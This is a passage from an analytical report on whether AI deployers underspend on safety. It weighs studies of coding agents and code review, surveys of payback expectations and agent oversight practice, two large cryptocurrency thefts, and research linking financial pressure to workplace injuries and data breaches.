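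With an older tool, GitHub Copilot, the extra work came even sooner but fell to different people. Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, became available to a limited group in June 2021 and supported five programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with 1,095 in other languages. The projects in supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code. Their pull requests also needed 2.4% more rework before reviewers accepted them, and the extra rework tended to grow over the following year.

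Xu and colleagues use this rework as their measure of technical debt, but it seems closer to repaying debt, since reviewers found the faults before the code entered the project. The programmers who gained speed didn't do most of this work. The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, or about ten more a year each, and submitted 19% fewer changes of their own. The least active quarter submitted 43.5% more. *AI Debt* describes the same problem in courts, schools and offices, where people often have to correct unchecked AI output that others produced. A firm that measures each team's output separately could easily credit one team with a gain and blame another for the resulting delay.

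Copilot in 2021 was far weaker than current agents, so the 2.4% figure is a poor guide to the size of the problem now. The speed of the effect is more relevant. When work is properly reviewed, the firm bears the cost of carelessness before the work goes into use.

### A company that doubled its output

A company that pays its programmers and sells its software is a better comparison for a deployer than an open-source project, because volunteers can abandon a tool or the whole project whenever they like. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer merged into the company's code.

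The company met the goal after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same code than a new feature.

This is the best evidence against the view that the debt comes due within months. If fast, lightly checked work caused serious trouble that soon, we would expect the company to have been undoing a growing share of that work by April 2026.

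However, the company checked its work less thoroughly. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, as their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

If those starting shares held in early 2025, the company had about nine times as many changes that no person reviewed. It also had about two-thirds more reviews with written comments. The total hours people spent on careful review therefore probably rose, even though a much larger share of the code was merged without it. The company measured merged pull requests, which, as He, Agarwal and colleagues point out, recorded the faster output but not this change in who checked the code. Whether the change left a debt depends on how well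 the AI reviewers work, which researchers have only begun to study.

A firm's expected loss can also grow while the share of changes that are reversed stays flat, because the loss depends on the number of bad changes. If output doubles and the share stays the same, that number doubles too. Reversals per developer rose by about 40% in the study's estimates. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. The data can't show whether the extra fixes dealt with new faults or with old ones that developers finally had time for. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they "cannot rule out quality costs".

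Review has become sparser elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no visible trace of AI. Since the two figures are so close, either reviewers have become less attentive to everything or much of the supposedly human code also came from AI. Fewer comments could also mean better code, so the decline doesn't establish that reviewers are missing more problems.

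### A precaution that takes a few pages

Some of the debt may take very little effort to avoid. Teams can store configuration files alongside their code with written instructions for AI agents, for example to follow the project's naming rules or to run a fault-checking program before declaring a task finished. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the projects in the agent study, comparing those that had such files with those that did not. The table covers the projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, 214 without files and 182 with them.

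| Change after agents arrived | Without configuration files | With configuration files |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| New lines of code | +48% | +69% |

Projects with the files had about half the increase in complexity of those without, and they lost no speed. If the files caused the difference, adding them would be among the best investments a software team could make.

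The instruction files may not have caused this result. Teams that write instructions for their agents may also review code more strictly or use better models. Only 3.8% of these projects added any instruction files before the month they started using agents. Some teams probably wrote them because their code was already getting worse, which would make the files look less useful than they are. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

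Even so, a payback limit is unlikely to explain the missing files. A few pages of instructions take perhaps a day to write, and no finance department needs to approve that. Yet more than half of these projects had none. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also examined 441 private code collections belonging to 27 companies and found no such files in two-thirds of them, although some of those teams may not have used AI tools at all. Teams never revised about 74% of the files they did add.

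### Impatience or ignorance

The studies suggest that the more routine costs of unchecked work begin within weeks or months, so a short payback limit shouldn't stop a firm from spending money to avoid them. In a made-up example, a safeguard costs $60,000 and saves $10,000 a month in rework from the time trouble starts until the end of a five-year period. The table shows how the decision to buy it depends on when the trouble starts.

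| Trouble starts after | Payback period | Net present value at 10% | Decision with a one-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | $415,000 | Buy |
| 6 months | 12 months | $357,000 | Buy |
| 12 months | 18 months | $301,000 | Reject |
| 24 months | 30 months | $198,000 | Reject |

The one-year limit leads to a bad decision only when the trouble starts more than six months after the firm would have to pay for the safeguard. If a firm with this limit refuses the safeguard when the trouble would start at once, impatience can't be the whole reason. The firm most likely hasn't noticed the saving or doesn't believe in it.

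A short payback limit and moderate ignorance of the savings can still combine to cause underspending. Suppose skipping a safeguard causes trouble at once, but the finance department can see only part of what the safeguard would save because the rest is spread across other teams' working hours. With a one-year limit, the firm buys the safeguard only if it can see at least half of the saving, while a patient firm that counts all five years, discounted at 10%, needs to see only about an eighth.

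There are two other reasons not to blame everything on ignorance. First, experienced contributors in the Copilot study must have known that they were reviewing more code, but they had no way to make the people who caused the extra work bear it. Similarly, a product manager inside a deployer may know that another team will do the repairs. Second, in Anderson and Newell's study of energy audits, factories had a written estimate of what each project would save and still turned down almost half of the projects. If deployers behave like those factories, a debt register will change some decisions but leave many others unchanged.

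A fair test would give some deployers, but not others, an estimate of what their skipped checks already cost them in rework. If ignorance of this cost is the main problem, the deployers who get the estimate should start spending more on safety within a few months, with no change to their payback limits.

### Faults that take years to appear

Code quality is only a proxy for safety. Messy code can be harmless, and an agent with well-written code can still send money to a fraudster. The coding studies measured warnings, complexity, rework and reversals, not accidents, injuries or financial losses, and most followed projects for only about six months to a year after the change. They can show how soon common, mild faults begin to cause problems, but dangerous faults may be rare and severe.

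The rarer a fault is, the longer a firm waits on average to see it. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a day. A fault that affects one case in a thousand will appear about once a day, and the firm will learn of it in the first week if it monitors the agent's work. The average wait is 2.7 years for a fault that affects one case in a million, and 27 years for one that affects one in ten million.

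Suppose that a one-in-ten-million failure would cost $20 million. The firm's expected loss is $730,000 a year, but it has about an 83% chance of getting through five years without a failure, so a clean record would prove little, as in the earlier monitoring example.

A rare failure can still happen early, though. The expected loss begins on the first day, so a $200,000 safeguard that removed it would, on paper, pay for itself in just over three months. Even a firm with a very short payback limit should buy it if it trusts the estimate. But proof that the estimate was right comes late, and a finance chief who counts only losses the firm has already suffered will reject the safeguard whatever the payback limit is.

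Some harms build up slowly. A hiring system may treat applicants unfairly for years before anyone sues, and the people overseeing an AI system may lose their skills just as slowly. In those cases, a short payback limit can lead even a firm that understands the risk to spend too little on safety, because most of the cost of the harm falls after the limit.

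## What AI deployers spend on safety and how fast they expect returns

The four views disagree on matters of fact, including whether deployers have short horizons and whether they spend little on safety. Even if both are true, pressure for quick results may not be the cause of the low spending, and it would still be unclear which remedies would raise it. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of how soon deployers expect returns from AI, but a much poorer idea of what they spend on safety.

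### How soon AI should pay, and how soon it does

Most of the payback figures come from companies that sell advice. Deloitte's *AI ROI* and an investor survey by BCG (2026) both come from consultancies that help clients adopt AI. Forrester, which published *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026*, sells research to technology executives. Teneo advises chief executives on public relations. PYMNTS, which published *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026), covers payments and digital commerce.

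| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, August–September 2025 | 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, all at organisations already using AI | Most got a satisfactory return on a typical use within two to four years, and 6% in under a year |
| Forrester, 2025 | More than 1,400 people who make decisions about AI, worldwide | Nearly half expect payback within a year, and 14% commit to three years |
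| Teneo, October–November 2025 | About 400 professional investors | 53% expect a positive return in six months or less |
| Teneo, same survey | Chief executives of public companies with revenue of $10 billion or more | 84% expect new AI projects to take longer than six months |
| BCG, 2026 | 544 investors | 87% expect AI to improve companies' finances materially within two years |
| PYMNTS, June 2026 | 60 technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | At least half in each industry expect full payback in five to six years, and 5–10% already have it |

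Nearly half of Forrester's respondents therefore expect to recover their money at least a year sooner than most of Deloitte's did. Deloitte similarly contrasts its figure of two to four years with the seven to 12 months that firms supposedly expect of technology investments. But the shorter figure comes from a 2024 web page by Amazon's cloud-computing business, which sells technology, and not from Deloitte's respondents, so Forrester's figure is better evidence of what firms want.

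The investors' answers differ less than they seem to, since anyone who expects a return within six months also expects one within two years. Still, they suggest that many investors are more impatient than the people running the projects. Maruccia's *Most CEOs are ready to spend even more on AI in 2026* reports that Teneo also found that fewer than half of current AI projects had delivered a return. In a PwC survey that Alexis covered for CFO Dive, 81% of senior executives said their companies were at least a year away from "meaningful returns" beyond efficiency gains.

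Consultancies have a financial interest in these results. Deloitte advises firms to treat AI as a deep organisational change that takes long-term investment, and it earns fees from helping with such changes. A client who believes that returns take three years is less likely to cancel the contract after one. The executives who answered were also mostly judging programmes they help to run. The answers still have some value, but both biases could make some failed projects look like long-term investments that need more time.

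The surveys also measure different things. In PYMNTS's sample, at least 90% of firms in each industry rated their return on AI over the past year as positive, but at most 10% said the investment was already delivering its return. PYMNTS suggests that firms see some benefit now and expect to recover the full cost much later. Three executives could give different answers about the same project, depending on what they count as a return. Suppose a project costs $480,000 and, after three months of setup, earns a net $20,000 a month. It starts earning in the fourth month, which an investor might call a positive return within six months. It recovers its cost after 27 months, and a firm that wants to earn 50% on top of its outlay has to wait 39 months.

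### Firms keep paying for AI that pays back slowly

Surveys by central banks and academics, who have no AI services to sell, measure how much AI has changed firms so far. This gives a rough check on whether returns are really slow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on jobs or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. The survey covered nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

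*Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) surveyed about 6,000 firms for the European Central Bank. About 70% used AI, but only 7% used it significantly, and users were no more productive on average than non-users. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance executives in the United States. On average, the executives reported that AI had raised their firms' output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, more than the change in revenue could account for. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because the revenue comes later.

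These surveys include many firms that hardly use AI, so they can't confirm Deloitte's payback figure of two to four years. But they make it hard to believe that most deployers have been getting their money back within twelve months.

Deployers that held AI to a one-year payback limit and forecast its returns correctly would have rejected almost every typical use in Deloitte's survey. Yet 91% of respondents planned to increase their AI investment over the following year. Agents, which probably need the most oversight, were even slower to produce returns. Only 10% of the organisations using them reported a significant return, and a third expected to wait three to five years. Nearly half of respondents apply different timeframes or expectations to agents than to AI that only generates text or images, so their payback limits are evidently flexible.

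Some of these firms may have expected quick returns when they approved their first projects, but a firm that raises its budget after those projects pay back slowly is no longer enforcing a one-year limit. Fear of rivals seems to be a large part of why firms do this. An executive at a consumer goods company told Deloitte, "If we do not do it, someone else will." In another survey by BCG (2026), half of the 640 chief executives believed that their job stability depended on getting AI right by 2026.

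This is a problem for the simplest version of the short-horizon view. The audited factories that turned down energy projects with a two-year payback were applying a strict limit to routine savings, but many deployers seem to exempt AI from such limits because they consider it strategic. The view could still be right if firms exempt the AI system but not its safeguards, so that a firm would wait three years for an agent to pay off but refuse to wait two years for the monitoring to do so.

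The way small firms buy AI could produce this double standard without anyone intending it. Baslandze and colleagues found that small companies mainly pay for AI as an operating expense, such as a software subscription. A subscription has almost no upfront cost to recover, so a payback limit doesn't apply. If the firm then wants to build a test environment or redesign its access controls, it has to pay upfront, and it may apply a payback limit to that spending that it never applied to the agent.

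Larger firms can have a similar problem when they judge an AI system and its safeguards as one project. Suppose an agent costs $1 million to introduce and earns a net $500,000 a year, so it pays back in two years. The firm considers adding the $400,000 monitoring system from the earlier example, which costs $100,000 a year to run and prevents $300,000 a year of expected losses. If the finance department counts the avoided losses, the whole project still pays back in two years. If it counts only money that will show up in the accounts, payback takes three and a half years. In that case, a manager who has promised a quick return can shorten payback by 18 months by leaving out the monitoring.

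Many managers have to promise quick returns. *The big AI New Year's resolution for businesses in 2026* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports a survey of 3,700 executives by Kyndryl, an IT services company. 61% of chief executives felt more pressure to show returns on AI than a year earlier, and 65% disagreed with their finance chief about its long-term value.

### How much money there is to spend

A typical firm's safety budget has to be small because its AI budget is small. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey had revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, and it planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. The $400,000 monitoring system would cost more than eleven times that. If the firm spent a tenth of its AI budget on safety, the $3,500 would pay for a person to check 875 of the agent's decisions at $4 each.

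The mean was $8.3 million, about 240 times the median, because a few very large firms spend far more than the rest. A survey that counted every firm equally could therefore show that most deployers spend almost nothing on safety, but it would show little about the banks and insurers whose agents handle most of the money.

The figures from Baslandze and colleagues cover AI spending as a whole. Forrester has some evidence on safeguards, but it concerns policies rather than budgets. Nearly three-quarters of the organisations it surveyed had a written AI policy, but most of these policies covered only basics such as data use and copyright, and few required training in responsible use. About 40% of respondents named security and risk as their top concern. Forrester, which advises clients on this kind of problem, adds that pressure to move fast "often trumps safeguards", but it gives no figure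 for how often.

A written policy is also a poor measure of spending. One firm can copy a policy from a template in an afternoon, while another firm with no policy may employ ten people to check what its AI agents do.

### What teams do to keep agents under control

Engineers who build agents provide better evidence of what firms do. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Most of their results concern the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or on trial. Some of the teams built agents for other companies, so not all were deployers.

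These teams limited their agents' autonomy. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own work. Several gave the agent read-only access, made it work in a test copy of the system, or limited it to the permissions of the employee using it. Teams also tended to launch inside the company first, where mistakes did less harm and experts were available to catch them.

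Little of the cost of restricting an agent would appear in a safety budget. Read-only access costs almost nothing to set up, but the firm gives up whatever the agent could have earned by making changes itself. If an agent could save $300,000 a year working alone but saves $200,000 when it has to stop for approval, the approval requirement costs the firm $100,000 a year that its accounts will not show. A deployer with a very small safety budget may therefore be quite cautious, and its budget may have to grow when it gives the agent more freedom.

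The teams relied heavily on people to judge whether an agent's work was right. They used human checking to evaluate 74% of the agents, checking by another AI model for 52%, and fixed rules for 42%. Only 31 people answered this question, so even if they were a random sample, the true share for human checking could be anywhere from about 59% to 90%. They weren't a random sample, because Pan and colleagues found many of them through their own professional networks.

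Human checking also protects less than you might infer from that percentage. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An expert who approves an agent's suggestions all day sees each one before forming a judgment.

Formal tests were much less common. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known correct answers. Instead, they compared versions on live users, asked experts for their opinion, or watched the agent in use. Teams that wanted a test set had to build it themselves, which in some regulated fields took months of collecting and labelling data. One agent handled insurance approvals for clinicians, and its team often learned of errors only through later financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

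This pattern partly matches the short-horizon view's prediction that firms will underspend on durable safeguards such as test sets while still paying for reviewers. But many of the teams had access limits, which are also durable. The teams also gave other reasons for not having test sets. In regulated fields there was no public data to start from, and some agents differed so much from client to client that one test set would not have worked for all of them. Pan and colleagues didn't ask about payback limits, so their study can't distinguish firms that think tests would take too long to pay off from firms that don't know how to write them.

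The results fit the sceptics' view at least as well. A team that launches an agent inside the company, restricts it and adds checks as the team learns is following the best strategy in Böhme and Moore's model when failures are small and visible. The sceptics' argument is weaker for security. The teams interviewed put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security and trusted the restrictions to keep it safe, although 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data. A leak of such data may go unnoticed for months, and the firm can't learn from it until someone discovers it.

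When respondents ranked their development priorities, 38% put technical performance (including reliability) first, 17% compliance, and 3% governance. The 3% may understate how much teams work on safety, because making an agent more reliable also makes it safer in many ways, and engineers may think of governance as another department's job.

The study is also more than a year old, and agents have become far more capable since then. Teams have probably loosened some of these limits, as the software company that doubled its output did when it had people review a smaller share of its code.

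### Two very large losses

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with the help of one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September, they posed as recruiters and persuaded a second engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied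 five wallets of one currency, and they then moved on to others.

Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted, which left the thieves with roughly $3.45 billion. Binance has promised to cover all customer losses.

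Not all of the sum should be counted as a loss from AI, because the attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have reached the other two without the AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says that the other steps, including the abuse of an overly broad deployment permission, were conventional and that "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells security software, but most of the advice in the interview is cheap to follow. For example, engineers can run outside code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards.

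The theft is poor evidence that short payback limits cause underspending. At a loss of $3.45 billion, a safeguard costing $1 million a year is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by just 0.03 percentage points. A company that trusted this estimate would buy the safeguard under any ordinary payback limit. Narrowing a permission or limiting what an internal AI tool can reach also needs little upfront spending. More likely, either nobody had recognised the danger, which would fit the hidden-debt view, or somebody had but the company kept postponing the work.

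If Binance keeps its promise to customers, it will bear most of the direct loss itself. It therefore had a strong reason to prevent the theft, and the view that others bear the losses doesn't fit this case well either. The company says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and an exchange holding billions of dollars will attract the most capable thieves however much it spends, so the size of the loss doesn't prove that Binance spent little.

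OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) describes a smaller theft. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard wallets. The tools missed a flaw in how two parts of the software worked together, and thieves took more than $100 million in bitcoin. Customers keep their own bitcoin on these devices, so they presumably bear the loss unless Coinkite compensates them. A seller in that position has less reason than Binance to pay for a second review by people.

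The summary is AI-generated and doesn't show whether human reviewers would have found the flaw. If they would also have missed it, replacing them with AI saved money without making the wallets less safe.

Neither case is enough to work out how much other deployers should spend. Both became known because the losses were enormous, and deployers whose agents cause little or no loss don't make the news. To calculate its expected loss, a firm also needs to know how many similar deployers had no such incident. If a thousand firms had the same weakness and one of them lost $3.45 billion to theft each year, each firm's expected annual loss would be $3.45 million. With ten thousand firms, it would be $345,000, and a $1 million safeguard would no longer be worth buying.

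### Low spending and underspending

Of two deployers with the same safety budget, one can be spending too much and the other too little. Suppose each spends $50,000 a year, and the first $100,000 of spending would halve the expected loss, as in the earlier version of Gordon and Loeb's model. One firm's agent drafts internal reports, and its failures would cost $80,000 a year with no safeguards. Even the first dollar spent on safety would save only 80 cents, so this firm should spend nothing, and spending $50,000 leaves it about $23,000 a year worse off. The other firm's agent pays suppliers, and the expected loss with no safeguards is $1 million a year. That firm should spend about $216,000, and by spending only $50,000 it loses about $184,000 a year more than it needs to.

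To tell these two firms apart, a researcher must estimate the losses that more spending would have prevented, and many deployers don't collect the data needed to do that. Only 39% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with the software or people they might replace, and for 26% the respondents said no meaningful comparison existed. Without a comparison, a firm can't tell whether its agent makes more expensive mistakes than its staff did.

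The surveys therefore provide fairly strong evidence about payback horizons but weak evidence about safety spending. Many deployers want AI to pay back within a year, but they keep investing when it takes longer. Their formal tests and policies are often limited, though many also restrict what their agents can do. These figures don't show whether those measures together are too little.

None of these surveys links a deployer's payback limit to its safety budget. Forrester comes closest, because it asked the same 1,400 people about payback and about AI policies. But it reports the two sets of answers separately, so its report doesn't show whether firms that want their money back within a year have weaker policies than the 14% that commit to three years. Comparing those policies still wouldn't show how much the firms spend on safety.

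The central banks could collect better data fairly cheaply. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications* (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026), written for the Bank of Canada, analyses 314 firms' answers to six questions about AI, covering how they use it, capital spending, jobs and reasons for not adopting it. Two more questions would provide much of the missing data: what is the longest payback period the firm would accept for an AI safeguard, and what share of its AI spending goes to testing, monitoring and human review? Researchers would still need to know what each firm's AI agents are allowed to do, because a firm that lets an agent only read documents has far less to lose than one that lets it make payments.

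## Whether firms cut safety under pressure for short-term results

Researchers have not yet compared AI deployers' safety budgets with the pressure on those firms for short-term results, but they have made similar comparisons for workplace injuries and data breaches. Firms prevent both partly through training, supervision and maintenance, which cost money now and bring benefits slowly.

Three kinds of pressure are easy to confuse. Impatient investors may sell a company's shares whenever its profit dips, even if the money went into something valuable. Managers whose pay depends on this year's profit or share price may cut useful spending whether or not investors want them to. A firm that is short of cash may have to turn down good investments even if its owners and managers are patient. The first two can lead to managerial myopia, which means sacrificing a firm's long-run value to improve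 its short-run results. A firm that goes without a safeguard because it can't raise the money isn't being myopic.

Pressure to reach a profit target also affects different safeguards than a payback limit does. Suppose a company with 50 million shares is heading for a profit one cent per share below its target. It needs another $500,000 of profit, or $625,000 before tax at a 20% rate. Postponing the $400,000 monitoring system from the earlier example would add at most $180,000 to this year's pre-tax profit by saving the $100,000 yearly running cost and an $80,000 share of the purchase price, which accountants would normally spread over the system's five-year life. Cutting $625,000 of human review would close the gap.

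| Pressure | Safety spending most at risk |
|---|---|
| Payback limit | Monitoring systems, test environments, access controls |
| Profit target for this year | Reviewers' wages, training, repeated tests |
| Shortage of cash | Anything the firm must pay for now, especially large purchases |

### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

Financial analysts forecast listed companies' profit per share, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

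Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether workers get hurt when companies try to avoid missing analysts' earnings forecasts. They matched injuries reported to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2002 to 2011 with the financial results of the 868 firms that owned the workplaces. They treated a firm as under pressure if it met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, because such firms are more likely to have taken special steps to reach it.

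According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at firms that just met earnings forecasts and 3.69 at other firms. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences, the rate was 5% to 15% higher at the firms that just met forecasts. Some of these firms met their forecasts by luck, so the effect may be larger at those that actually squeezed their staff or budgets. If only a third did so, an average difference of 12% would mean a difference of 36% at those firms.

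There is some evidence against the objection that troubled firms may both cut spending and have more accidents. Trouble should be more common among firms that missed their forecasts, but a smaller share of those firms' workplaces had high injury rates. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* adds that the 5% to 15% figure compares periods when a company just met its forecast with other periods, after controls for unobserved factors. The result is therefore unlikely to come from companies that are always dangerous or badly run. It could still come from a temporary problem that made managers scramble to meet the forecast and also made work more dangerous.

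Caskey and Ozel found signs of two causes. Injuries rose when firms under pressure made unusually large cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can easily change and which includes advertising, research and administration. Injuries also rose with output per employee, and a 10% increase in that output went with about 1% more injuries at firms under pressure than at the others. Some of the harm may therefore come from faster work or longer hours, without any cut in the safety budget. A firm that deploys AI could likewise reduce safety without cutting that budget if it asked its reviewers to approve twice as many of an agent's decisions per hour.

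Discretionary spending is a poor measure of safety spending. If safety makes up 5% of a firm's discretionary spending, the firm could cut the total by 10% by reducing only its advertising. The share also varies widely between firms. Patterson-UTI, an American drilling company, estimated that it spent $150 million on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010, equal to 32% of its selling and administrative expenses. Researchers use the broad measure because companies rarely track safety spending separately, let alone publish it.

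Random errors in this measure would tend to make the link between safety cuts and injuries look weaker than it is. But the measure may also reflect other changes that cause accidents, such as layoffs that leave inexperienced people doing unfamiliar work. The study is good evidence that injuries rise when firms are under pressure to meet forecasts, but weaker evidence that safety cuts are the reason.

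Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between short-term pressure and injuries in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more, and in firms that depend on government contracts. Short-term pressure therefore seems to do more damage when someone other than the firm bears the losses. A firm may protect its workers even in a bad quarter if it would lose money or customers when they are injured.

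### Spending cuts and data breaches

Data breaches are closer to AI failures than injuries are, because firms prevent them with monitoring, access controls and trained staff. *The impact of managerial myopia on cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied US firms from 2005 to 2017 and found that those making unusually large cuts to discretionary spending were more likely to suffer a data breach. Most of the link came from firms that seemed to be cutting to meet short-term profit targets.

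The link was stronger where managers held more short-term share-based incentives, which fits the pay explanation. It was also stronger where share prices reacted more to profit news and where few institutions held large stakes, which fits the impatient-investor explanation. Institutions with large stakes have more reason to look beyond one quarter and enough votes to influence managers. These differences make it less likely that general financial trouble explains the whole result.

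The spending measure has the same weakness as in the injury study, although it may track security spending somewhat more closely here. Chong reports in *Interim dollar gains, cybersecurity pains* that the researchers think myopic managers spend too little on research, software, recruitment and training. The last three clearly affect security, but the measure would also count a cut in drug research, for example.

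The order of events is also uncertain, because a breach can lead to spending cuts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Earnings Management in Firms with Data Security Breaches*, found that breached firms were more likely to raise their reported profits by changing their operations. He, Huangfu and Walton (2022), in *Cybersecurity Breaches in the Supply Chain and Earnings Management*, found a similar response after breaches at a firm's customers or suppliers. A firm that has just paid for a breach may cut spending to meet its profit target, so even the concentration of breaches among firms that seem to be meeting their targets doesn't show that the cuts came first.

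It is hard to tell whether a firm cut security before or after a breach began, because attackers may have been inside its systems for months before anyone noticed. The discovery dates that firms report are not always reliable either. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, found a jump in share sales by company insiders in the ten days before the reported date, which suggests that some firms knew earlier than they admitted. A firm that cuts its monitoring will also discover fewer of its breaches, which would make the cuts look less harmful than they are.

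Chen and colleagues also found that firms seem to raise discretionary spending when others in their industry announce breaches. The firms that raised spending may have realised they were spending too little, but a patient firm would also spend more after learning that attacks were more likely than it had thought, as the sceptics' argument about learning predicts.

Chang (2025), in *Privacy Lost?*, avoids some of these problems by counting the third-party trackers on companies' own websites. These are pieces of code that collect data about visitors and share it with other companies. Firms that narrowly beat the previous year's profit used more trackers than was normal for their industry, type of site and year, by about 20% of average use. Tracking tended to rise two months before the end of the financial year. Only about 19% of these firms tracked less intensively in the following year, so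 the increase often persisted.

Trackers bring in visitors and make advertising more effective, so these firms were taking more risks with their customers' privacy to increase profit, rather than to save money on safety. The effect was weaker where privacy was a serious business risk for the industry or where a board committee oversaw the firm's use of data. A deployer could similarly take on more risk at no upfront cost by letting an AI agent act without approval, and the change might not appear in its safety budget.

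### Firms that are short of cash

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) tested whether injuries rise when firms have trouble paying for safety. Their data cover 2,251 listed US firms from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries were 5.6% higher the next year, and injuries that kept people off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Debt in later years had no such link with injuries, so it's unlikely that the result comes from firms borrowing to pay for accidents.

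Since indebted firms may differ in other ways, Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let companies bring foreign profits back to the United States cheaply. Injuries fell at firms that had such profits.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, firms with large debts about to fall due had trouble replacing them. Injuries rose at those firms.
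- As oil prices changed during the 2000s, oil companies had more or less cash for their other businesses. Injuries at those other businesses fell when oil prices were high.

The three results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The evidence from each event has its own weaknesses. Injury trends at the firms hit by the credit crisis already differed from those at the comparison firms, and the oil result comes from only 19 companies. But a single alternative explanation is unlikely to account for all three results.

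Other data don't clearly support the link. Cohn and Wardlaw found no relation between ordinary changes in cash flow and injuries when they compared each workplace with itself over time. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) used OSHA data for a similar period in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* and found no clear link between debt and injuries. In their estimates, firms with more free cash flow had more injuries. The evidence that money problems make workplaces more dangerous is fairly good for sudden shocks but mixed for normal differences between firms.

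A short payback limit may be sensible for a firm that is short of cash. If the firm can't borrow $400,000, it has to choose between the monitoring system and other expenses, such as payroll. It would gain from the system over five years only if it survived long enough. A loan or a supplier that accepts monthly payments might help, but telling its managers to be more patient won't.

The cuts may still cost these firms money. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower market value, and estimated that each injury cost the firm about $99,000. The estimate depends on many assumptions, and poor management could cause both injuries and low market value. If the estimate is roughly right, many safety measures would have paid for themselves had the firm been able to afford them.

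### Firms under closer watch

Bradley and colleagues found lower injury rates at firms covered by more stock analysts, the opposite of what we might expect if stock market pressure makes work more dangerous. In 31,336 yearly reports from workplaces between 2002 and 2011, the injury rate was 16.4% lower at firms at the 75th percentile of analyst coverage than at firms at the 25th. They argue that analysts watch for risks to a company's profits, and that managers pay more attention to safety when somebody may ask about it. Managers at firms with more analysts did discuss safety more often in calls with them.

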